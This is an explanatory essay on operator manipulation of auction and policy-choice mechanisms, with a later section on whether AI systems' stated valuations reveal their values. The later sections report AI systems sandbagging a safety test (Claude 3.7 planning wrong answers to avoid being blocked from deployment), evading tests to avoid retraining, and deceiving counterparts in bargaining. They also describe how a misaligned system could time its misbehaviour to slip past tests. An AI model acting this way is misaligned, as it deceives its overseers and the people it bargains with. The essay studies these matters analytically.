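Akbarpour and Li proved that an auction can't have all the properties an operator and its bidders might want. They consider the sale of one item by an auctioneer who wants revenue and talks to each bidder privately. Each bidder knows only what the item is worth to them. The values are independent and come from the same distribution, which has to satisfy a technical condition called regularity. Only the winner pays. Among the auctions that bring in the highest possible expected revenue under these assumptions, none is static (each bidder acts once, without seeing what the others have done), strategyproof and credible. Each of the standard formats has two of the three properties:

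| Auction, with the best minimum price | Static | Strategyproof | Credible |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-price | Yes | No | Yes |
| Second-price | Yes | Yes | No |
| Ascending | No | Yes | Yes |

In a first-price auction the winner pays her own bid, so the auctioneer gains nothing by lying about the other bids. But for honest bidding to be the best strategy whatever the other bidders do, the winner's payment has to depend on their bids. An auctioneer who has already seen every bid can then overstate the ones that set the price.

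An ascending auction avoids this because the auctioneer never learns how much the winner would have paid. Suppose the item is worth nothing to the auctioneer, and each bidder's value is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $10. At $8, only one bidder is left. The auctioneer can sell to her at that price, or pretend that a rival is still bidding and push on to $9. Her value is equally likely to be anything from $8 to $10, so there is an even chance that she will quit before $9. Pushing on therefore brings in $4.50 on average, while selling now brings in a certain $8.

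The trilemma disappears if all bidders announce their bids publicly and at the same time. Akbarpour and Li argue that this is uncommon, because many bidders use secret signals, telephones or the internet. Christie's and Sotheby's may legally call out invented bids. Ascending auctions are also impractical for some internet advertising, where the sale has to finish in milliseconds.

Akbarpour and Li's theorem concerns a single item, so it doesn't directly cover a policy that Ana and Ben share. But the reason for the conflict also applies to VCG, where Ana's charge must depend on Ben's report and the operator has read both reports.

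### Choosing the options, the default and the weights

An operator may not need to lie about anyone's report, because normalisation rules also depend on choices that the operator usually makes itself. It can use these choices to steer the outcome while following the announced rule exactly.

Under mutual-worth scaling, the weight on Ben's points is Ana's greatest possible gain over the default divided by his. C wins at weights between 0.5 and 1.25, A below that range and B above it, so the operator can get any of the three by declaring a suitable default:

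| Declared default | Ana's greatest gain | Ben's greatest gain | Weight on Ben's points | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 10 | 4 | 2.50 | B |
| C | 3 | 4 | 0.75 | C |
| A on four days out of five, C on the fifth | 0.6 | 8.8 | 0.07 | A |

If C is the default, it scores 0 and every other policy scores less. A developer could make C the actual default by switching the assistant to it as a "temporary setting" a week before asking for reports.

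The min-max result depends on which options are listed, though not on the default. Adding policy E, which deletes Ana's files, makes B win. Adding instead a policy that deletes Ben's files, worth −30 to him and 0 to Ana, makes A win with 1.00 to C's 0.85. Under mean-max, listing an existing policy twice can be enough to change the winner. An operator could defend each addition by saying it is just listing everything the assistant could do.

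Weights can raise revenue as well as change the winner. Suppose the operator runs VCG with dollar values and says that Ben's dollars should count for more because he is poorer. If it reads the reports before choosing the weight, it can count each of his dollars as $2.49. A still wins, by $1,000 to $999 for C, so Ben gains nothing from the higher weight, but Ana's charge rises from $200 to $498. At a weight above 2.5, the assistant would switch to C and the operator would lose this income, so an operator that knows the reports can set the weight just below 2.5.

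### When the developer has its own stake

The developer may also be a stakeholder. For instance, some policies cost more to run than others, and the developer could reasonably ask for its costs to count. But it would then report its own valuation after reading everyone else's.

Suppose the developer takes part in the min-max sum as a third party, and truly values A at 1, C at 0.8, B at 0.2 and D at 0. With honest reports, C wins with 2.1 to A's 2.0. The developer can make A win by reporting C as 0.69. Ben needed to know or guess Ana's numbers to tell the same kind of lie, but the developer has them in its database, so keeping reports secret between stakeholders doesn't protect them from the developer.

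VCG charges wouldn't give the developer a reason to report honestly if it also collected them. Suppose D saves it $300 in computing costs and the other policies save it nothing. If it reports this honestly, A wins and Ana is charged $420, which is the $300 plus the $120 that D is worth to Ben. If the developer claims that D saves it $879, A still wins and Ana pays $999. If it claims so much that D wins, it owes the resulting charge to itself. Giving the charges to an unconnected third party would restore the developer's reason to report honestly.

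The operator can also profit by overstating costs. The $100 upgrade to the assistant was worth $80 to Ana and $70 to Ben, and they paid $30 and $20. If the operator waits for their reports and then claims that the upgrade costs $149, it still goes ahead, but they pay $79 and $69. The operator collects $148 instead of $50. The honest charges covered only half the cost, so the motive may not be pure greed, but Ana and Ben didn't agree to charges based on an inflated cost.

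Private costs also cause trouble for the first-price auction, the credible choice for a one-round sale. *Dynamic Threats to Credible Auctions* (Banchio, Skrzypacz and Yang, 2025) shows that if only the seller knows her cost, no one-round auction is both credible and as profitable as possible. The best minimum price depends on her cost, so bidders can't tell which minimum she should be setting. An ascending auction is still both credible and as profitable as possible, but a Dutch auction, in which the price falls until someone accepts it, may not be.

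### Google's search auctions

Google's sale of text ads beside search results is probably the best-documented case of an operator using its control of an auction to raise prices. In August 2024 a federal court in Washington found that Google had unlawfully maintained monopolies in general search and in these ads. Trial slides in the US Department of Justice's *United States & Co-Plaintiff States v. Google LLC* quote the court's conclusion that Google "profitably raised prices substantially above the competitive level" and its finding that advertisers had come to receive less information in reports on the searches that triggered their ads.

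In an auction of this kind, the platform can raise the winner's price in a way it couldn't in a simple second-price auction, because it scores the quality of each advertisement as well as comparing bids. Suppose it ranks advertisements by bid times quality score and charges the winner the lowest bid that would have kept her in first place. She bids $5 with a score of 0.8, and the runner-up bids $4 with a score of 0.5. She pays 4 × 0.5/0.8, or $2.50. If the platform raises the runner-up's score to 0.7, she still wins but pays $3.50. Neither advertiser can easily tell whether the platform changed the score because it had a better estimate of quality or because it wanted more revenue.

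According to The Current, a trade publication, Judge Amit Mehta's 2025 remedies decision required Google to disclose changes to its auctions publicly, to stop it from raising prices by "secretly fine-tuning its ad auctions". The court's finding concerned monopoly prices, though, while Akbarpour and Li's problem is an operator that breaks the rules it has announced. An operator that keeps the right to adjust its formula can raise prices without breaking any of those rules.

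The European Commission wrote to advertisers with concerns that Google had been "artificially increasing the clearing price" of search auctions. Google responded in February 2026 that a real-time auction sets its prices and takes competition and advertisement quality into account. The Commission had not opened a formal investigation at that point, as Foo reported in *Google targeted by EU antitrust probe over online ad price practices*. In the American case, both sides have appealed. They asked the appeals court to hear arguments as soon as 9 December 2026, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*.

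### Which remedies close which levers?

| Remedy | False or invented reports | Weights | Options and default | Developer's own valuation and costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing the rule | Open | Closed if it gives the numbers in advance | Closed only for changes after publication | Open |
| Locking in reports cryptographically | Closed for real parties; invented ones have to guess | Open | Open | The developer can still lie, but can't wait to see the others |
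| Proving that the rule was followed | Closed for real parties; invented ones still pass | Closed if fixed in advance | Open | Open |
| Outside audit | Closed if the auditor can trace accounts | Closed | Partly closed | Partly closed |

Publishing the rule lets Ana check the arithmetic only if she also knows what Ben reported. In a household she can ask him. Among thousands of strangers the operator would have to publish everyone's reports, which sacrifices privacy and helps people like Ben lie more effectively next time. Publishing only the price doesn't help much, because every loser can believe that someone else made the second-highest bid. Publication works better for the weights, because the operator couldn't have tuned Ben's weight to 2.49 if it had announced that weight before anyone reported.

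On 2 September 2026, in a separate case about the technology that places advertisements on other websites, Judge Leonie Brinkema rejected a proposal to make Google publish the code for the final stage of its auction, PPC Land reported. But according to Digiday's *Can adland realistically reduce its reliance on Google’s vertically integrated ad stack?*, Google must document how it selected a winning advertisement, including the prices of the other candidates, and give publishers data on losing bids. Publishers can use this information to check individual results, but they still have to trust that the records are complete.

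With a cryptographic commitment, Ana sends the operator a scrambled version of her report, which it can't read and she can't later change. She reveals the key once all the scrambled reports are in, so the operator can't tailor an invented bid to the real ones. *Credible, Strategyproof, Optimal, and Bounded Expected-Round Single-Item Auctions for all Distributions* (2022) credits Matheus Ferreira and Matthew Weinberg with using this idea to avoid the trilemma in two rounds, assuming the auctioneer can't break the encryption.

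An operator could still submit several boxes of its own, containing bids of $7, $9 and $12, and open only those that turn out to be useful. If the highest real bid is $10, it opens the $9 box and leaves the $12 one shut. Ferreira and Weinberg's auction penalizes boxes that stay shut, but the penalty is enough to deter cheating only if very high valuations are rare. For some distributions with many of them, a cheating auctioneer can expect unlimited revenue where an honest one would earn a fixed amount. A later version, which combines the boxes with a rising price, works for every distribution but may take more rounds.

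All bidders also have to see the same boxes, but an operator that relays every message can show different boxes to different bidders. *Credible, Optimal Auctions via Public Broadcast* (2023) therefore gives participants a public channel where any of them can post and all the others see the message. *Credibility Trilemma in Polymatroidal Service Markets* (2026) notes that the two-round auction can be extended to a class of problems called matroids, such as selling several identical items to bidders who each want one, but is not credible beyond it. A single policy shared by everybody is outside that class, so the guarantees don't cover it.

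The operator can combine commitments with zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a calculation is correct without revealing its inputs. It would publish a proof that the winning policy and the charges follow from the locked reports under the announced rule. Ana could then verify her $200 charge without seeing Ben's valuations. But the proof would still be valid if one of the reports came from an account that the operator had opened itself, much as Ben opened a second one. It also would not show why E was on the list or whether C should have been the default.

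*Shill-Proof Auctions* (2024) studies such accounts. It calls an auction strongly shill-proof if the seller could never profit from bidding under false names, even if she knew what the item was worth to every bidder, and weakly shill-proof if she can't expect to profit when she lacks that knowledge. Every credible auction is at least weakly shill-proof. The stronger guarantee matters more for an AI assistant, because a developer with access to Ana's conversations may estimate her valuations quite well without opening her box.

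Only an outside auditor can investigate, for example, who owns an account, what the upgrade really cost, or why the developer switched the assistant to C the week before. The US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Final Judgment* (2025) in the Google search case provides for one. Google must report certain changes to its text-advertisement auction to a technical committee and to the plaintiffs, who can challenge any disclosure they think inadequate. It doesn't have to report experiments, which it generally runs on a fraction of its traffic, but it must disclose changes that result from them. The public disclosures must also protect its trade secrets.

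Such an audit depends on the cooperation of the company it examines. Google pays for the committee. Its members can't work for Google or its competitors during their service or for a year afterwards without the court's approval. The Knight-Georgetown Institute warns that Google has an incentive to adopt designs that formally comply but work poorly, and that the committee will have to actively look for them.

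It has also been slow to start. The US Department of Justice's *Plaintiffs’ First Status Report on Google’s Compliance with the Final Judgment* (2026) shows that in May the plaintiffs had not yet proposed which auction changes Google should report, and the two sides had not settled the agreement on access to source code and algorithms. A later report by the US Department of Justice (2026) shows that in August they were still discussing how to protect the committee's members and staff from legal costs.

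## Does an AI system's stated willingness to pay show what it values?

An operator could also ask the AI system for a valuation, perhaps because the system bargains on a user's behalf, or because someone thinks its own preferences should count. Suppose the operator asks what the system would pay to have policy C instead of policy B, and it outputs $500.

If Ana gave that answer under the VCG mechanism, the operator would learn something from it for three reasons. Her preferences are fairly stable, so she would say much the same next week. She has $500 and would rather keep it. She also expects the operator to collect whatever charge her report leads to.

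The assistant's answer meets none of these conditions by itself. A single reply can't show that the assistant would give the same figure in another conversation. The assistant has no savings and no reason to expect a bill, so it can name $5 million as easily as $5. It learned from text in which many people answer such questions with round sums, and this alone could explain the $500.

Asking a model to be sincere doesn't help much. *Value Leakage* (2026) asks language models to rate from 0 to 100 how much they would "personally enjoy" various activities, and tells them not to answer at random. A model could follow that instruction by giving sensible, consistent ratings without enjoying anything.

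### Exchange rates inferred from choices

Instead of asking for a figure, researchers can infer a model's prices from many simple choices. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, showed 23 language models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. The models had to say which they preferred by answering only "A" or "B". The researchers presented the pairs in both orders and fitted utilities to the answers with the formula

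chance of choosing x over y = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

μ is an outcome's average utility, σ is how much its utility varies from one answer to the next, and Φ is the standard normal distribution function, which converts the fraction into a probability. If the gap between the averages equals the denominator, the model chooses x 84% of the time.

The answers were quite consistent. In the largest models, the chance that preferences among three outcomes formed a cycle (x over y, y over z, and z over x) was below 1%. As models got larger, the utility of a gamble came closer to the average utility of its outcomes, as expected utility theory requires.

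To get exchange rates, Mazeika and colleagues varied the quantities and fitted a curve for each good:

U(N) = a ln(N) + b

N could be the number of lives saved in a particular country. If two countries have the same a, one life in the first matches *e* raised to the power (difference in b)/a lives in the second. Researchers inferred from the choices of OpenAI's GPT-4o that it valued 1 Japanese life as much as roughly 10 American lives, and its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American.

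Rates calculated this way magnify small errors. If the difference in b halves, the rate falls to its square root, for example from 10 to about 3.2. The prompt also doesn't specify that choosing one outcome means giving up the other, as it would in a real payment, so learning that you have received $30 doesn't imply that a stranger has died.

*Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) objects that forcing a choice can create a ranking. When GPT-4o compared lives in different countries on a five-point scale, it chose the midpoint, "No preference", for every pair. On a four-point scale without a midpoint, it ranked some countries above others. But the neutral answer could be a stock answer learned in training. The test also scored each country without calculating how many lives in one country the model would trade for a life in another. That omission matters because a habit of breaking ties in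 Japan's favour wouldn't explain why a model gives up several American lives for one Japanese life.

In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) had five models choose among 50 outcomes, either in answer to a bare question or while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The overall ranking of outcomes hardly changed, with an average rank correlation of 0.96 between contexts (1 would mean identical rankings). The exchange rates changed much more. For the median pair of outcomes, the highest rate across the five contexts was 2.47 times the lowest, and for money against human lives it was 1.89 times.

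In the school essay, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing an AI system from modifying itself above preventing one death in a given world region for six of the seven regions. It did so for two regions in the video script and for none in the other three contexts.

Trhlik and colleagues set the utility of "no change" to zero and calculate a rate by dividing one outcome's utility by another's. This method differs from counting lives, and the rate becomes erratic when the second utility is close to zero. That instability probably explains some of their most extreme shifts, but it affects the median much less.

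Prices in money can be even less stable. *Cash or Comfort?* (2025) tested how much compensation models would accept for an inconvenience to a user. With English prompts, the minimum that Mixtral and Llama accepted was between €1 and €10. In Chinese both refused anything under €1,000, as did Mixtral in Dutch. These minimums were at least 100 times higher than in English, whereas the amount people will accept as compensation is on average 3.3 times the amount they will pay.

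### What do models choose when they have to do the work?

Several studies compare what models say they prefer with what they choose, but the choice is often hypothetical too. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) compares the principles a model states in general terms with its decisions in detailed scenarios. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, object that telling a model it controls a runaway trolley doesn't give it a real choice.

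The result of such a comparison also depends on which answers the models may give. According to *Mind the Gap* (2026), allowing neutral answers when models state their preferences filters out weak preferences, and the remaining ones match the models' forced choices in scenarios much better. But if neutral answers are also allowed in the scenarios, many models always answer "Depends" or "Equal Preference", and the correlation between stated preferences and choices falls to around zero or below.

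Wang and colleagues made 20 models carry out the tasks they chose. In one experiment, each model chose between a shorter and a longer version of the same task. Models generally preferred the shorter version more strongly for tedious tasks, such as alphabetical sorting, than for creative ones, such as writing metaphors. In another experiment, models chose which of two questions to answer, and they avoided questions whose honest answer the asker wouldn't want to hear. The size of this effect implies that a model would pick such a question over an otherwise similar one only about 14% of the time. More capable models had stronger preferences and fewer cycles (preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A).

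These choices have consequences, which makes them better evidence than a typed number. They still don't show that converting 80 temperatures is bad for a model in any way, since the model could have learned to avoid tedious work by training on text from people who dislike such work. Some models also strongly favoured an option because of its position, and the researchers had to correct for this.

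The design could be extended to measure willingness to pay. Ana would do up to 20 hours of chores to move from D to A. An experimenter could similarly find the largest number of Roman numerals a model would convert to answer the question it prefers. The model would actually do the conversions, although nobody knows how much converting a numeral matters to it.

In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested whether models work harder for outcomes they rank highly. They first estimated the utilities of seven models from forced choices, and these utilities predicted 94% of further choices. The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for an imaginary competition. The researchers told each model that if its entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome from either the top or the bottom third of that model's ranking. Three other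 models judged the entries without seeing this promise.

| Comparison | How often judges preferred the first version |
|---|---|
| High-ranked outcome against low-ranked outcome | 51.2% |
| Instruction to make a strong effort against no such instruction | 76.8% |
| Harmful outcome against no stated outcome | 40.5% |

The first figure is indistinguishable from chance. The other two show that the models could change the quality of their work and that promised outcomes could affect it. Zhou and Ackerman conclude that coherent choices aren't evidence that a preference motivates a model outside those choices.

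The result should be interpreted cautiously because many of the low-ranked outcomes were also good. Three of the four sets of outcomes concerned saving lives, differing only in the religion, nationality or species of those saved. A model that values saving lives might work equally hard for high-ranked and low-ranked outcomes. The result still counts against using such utilities as prices, because a party should normally give up more for an outcome it values more.

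### Do models misstate their valuations when it pays?

A model can misreport a valuation assigned to it even if it has none of its own. In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) had two copies of the same model bargain over cheap goods such as a kilogram of rice. The prompt gave the buyer the highest price it should pay and the seller the lowest it should accept. For up to six rounds, both sides named a price and sent a message. They traded at the midpoint of their prices once the buyer's was at least as high as the seller's.

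Each of five models played 320 games. In some games both sides knew both limits, in some only one side did, and in the rest each side knew only its own. GPT-5.2 rated honesty on a scale where 0 means outright lies, 1 means true but misleading claims, 2 means withholding information without lying, and 4 means helping fully even against one's own interest.

The next table covers the games in which only one side knew both limits. That side's share is the part of the possible gain from trade that it received.

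| Model | Informed seller's share | Informed buyer's share | Seller's honesty | Buyer's honesty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 28.7% | 31.8% | 1.09 | 1.02 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 28.1% | 35.1% | 1.04 | 1.01 |
| GPT-5.2 | 32.7% | 36.9% | 1.20 | 1.16 |
| GPT-5.5 | 40.8% | 33.4% | 1.13 | 1.26 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 41.7% | 34.5% | 1.25 | 1.23 |

In one game, a seller whose lowest acceptable price was $1.29 offered $1.95 as a "fair price". But such tactics brought little benefit. Bargaining theory predicts that the informed side will get most of the gain, yet here it always got less than half. Miceli-Barone and colleagues explain that the uninformed side made ambitious demands and the informed side moved towards them.

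In the fine-tuning experiments of *Used Car Salesbots?*, training for profit made Qwen3-8B, a small model, better at bargaining and less honest. The reward was the model's own share of the gain, and nothing in it favoured deception.

Training the buyer lowered the price by about 45% of the possible gain in games where the buyer knew both limits, and lowered its honesty score by 0.35. Training the seller raised the price by 35% or 47%, depending on the training method, and lowered its honesty score by up to 0.72. In the 47% case, the average price was above the buyer's limit, so the untrained buyer lost money. When one model trained in both roles against itself, it closed fewer deals and total gains fell.

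These results come from a single small model with its written reasoning switched off, and the honesty scores depend on another model's judgement. Still, the drop in honesty isn't surprising, because the training rewarded profit under rules that make misreporting profitable. VCG charges would remove the profit from misreporting.

Second-price auctions provide a more direct test, since the best bid equals the bidder's value. *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders* (2025) reports that auction formats rank in the same order for language models as for people. If this holds widely, experiments with people are a rough guide to which formats suit AI bidders. But the experimenter in such auctions usually tells each bidder what the item is worth, so a truthful bid shows that the model used that number correctly, not that it wanted the item.

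### When the answer affects the system itself

A system may have more reason to misreport if its answer affects its own training or deployment. Suppose a developer asks each version of the assistant what it would pay to avoid retraining, and retrains any version that names a large sum. A version that wanted to avoid retraining would do best to answer $0. The developer would then get the same answer from versions that don't mind retraining and versions that mind a great deal.

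*AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar case from a safety test. Claude 3.7 read that a high score in biology would prevent its deployment and planned to give some wrong answers. It then reasoned that the question might be a test of its ethics, and submitted the correct answers.

The same problem can arise without any planning. If training rewards low figures, the system will report them more often, whatever it would otherwise choose. Kovařík and colleagues compare this to weeds that evolved to look like crops, so people failed to pull them out.

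They also model a developer that runs 1,000 tests and deploys a system for 10,000 tasks only if it never misbehaves in testing. If a misaligned system can recognise the tests, it behaves well in all of them and the developer learns nothing. If it can't, it has to use the same chance of misbehaving, p, in both settings. When good behaviour in deployment is worth nothing to it, it does best by maximising

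(1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰ × p

which is highest when p is 1/1,001. It then has a 37% chance of passing, and if it does pass, it misbehaves about 10 times in deployment.

One reason to measure a system's preferences through choices that look like ordinary work is that a system that hid them in such tests would also have to act against them much of the time in real use. But if it expects an unmistakable sign that it is in real use, it can hide them until that sign appears, and running more tests won't help.

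### Which checks could make the reports more informative?

An operator could introduce real stakes by giving the assistant 50 hours of computing time to use as it likes and deducting what it bids. The deductions would matter to the assistant only if it wanted the remaining hours, which is part of what the operator is trying to find out. Also, if each conversation starts afresh, the copy that makes a bid may not be the one that loses the hours.

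Repeating a question can expose random answers, but rewording it slightly isn't enough to show that the answers are stable. When Trhlik and colleagues had Llama 3.3 70B compare countries, paraphrasing significantly changed the results in 3 of 30 tests, while changing the task did so in 22 of 60. Consistent answers are also weak evidence of honesty, because in Armstrong's result on lying, the liar reports the complete utility function of another possible party, and that function needn't contain any contradictions.

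Comparing reports with behaviour discourages lying, because a system that lies has to give up outcomes it prefers in order to stay consistent. Evidence that reports match behaviour is mixed so far. Mazeika and colleagues asked models open questions, such as which painting they would save from a fire, and the largest models named the option with the highest estimated utility more than 60% of the time. However, this test still compares one answer with another. Zhou and Ackerman looked at the quality of work and found no effect of preferences on it.

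Inspecting a model's internal states could help if its words and behaviour are both misleading. Mazeika and colleagues trained simple statistical models, called linear probes, to predict utilities from a language model's internal activity. In larger models, the probes predicted choices almost as well as the utilities fitted directly to those choices. But the probes learned from the model's own answers, so if those answers were strategic, the probes would learn to predict the values the model pretended to have. Kovařík and colleagues think interpretability methods may be harder to deceive than ordinary tests. They also warn that penalising a system whenever a detector finds "deceptive thoughts" might only teach it to avoid the detector.

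An AI system's reports seem to carry some information about its values when they cover large sets of choices. The order of outcomes was nearly the same across very different tasks, and models showed coherent preferences even when they had to do the work they chose. An operator can use such patterns to predict what a system will choose, whether or not it wants anything the way a person does. It is more reasonable to conclude that a single typed price carries no information, because the figure may depend on the wording, the language, the task and whatever training rewarded, and the system usually loses nothing by giving it.

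Willingness-to-pay scaling needs the size of each price as well as the ranking, because the sizes determine the weights. Suppose the operator used the assistant's judgements to set the multiplier on Ben's original numbers. With a multiplier of 1, policy C would win. If the operator asked the assistant again as part of a different writing task and the multiplier rose to 2.47, policy B would win.
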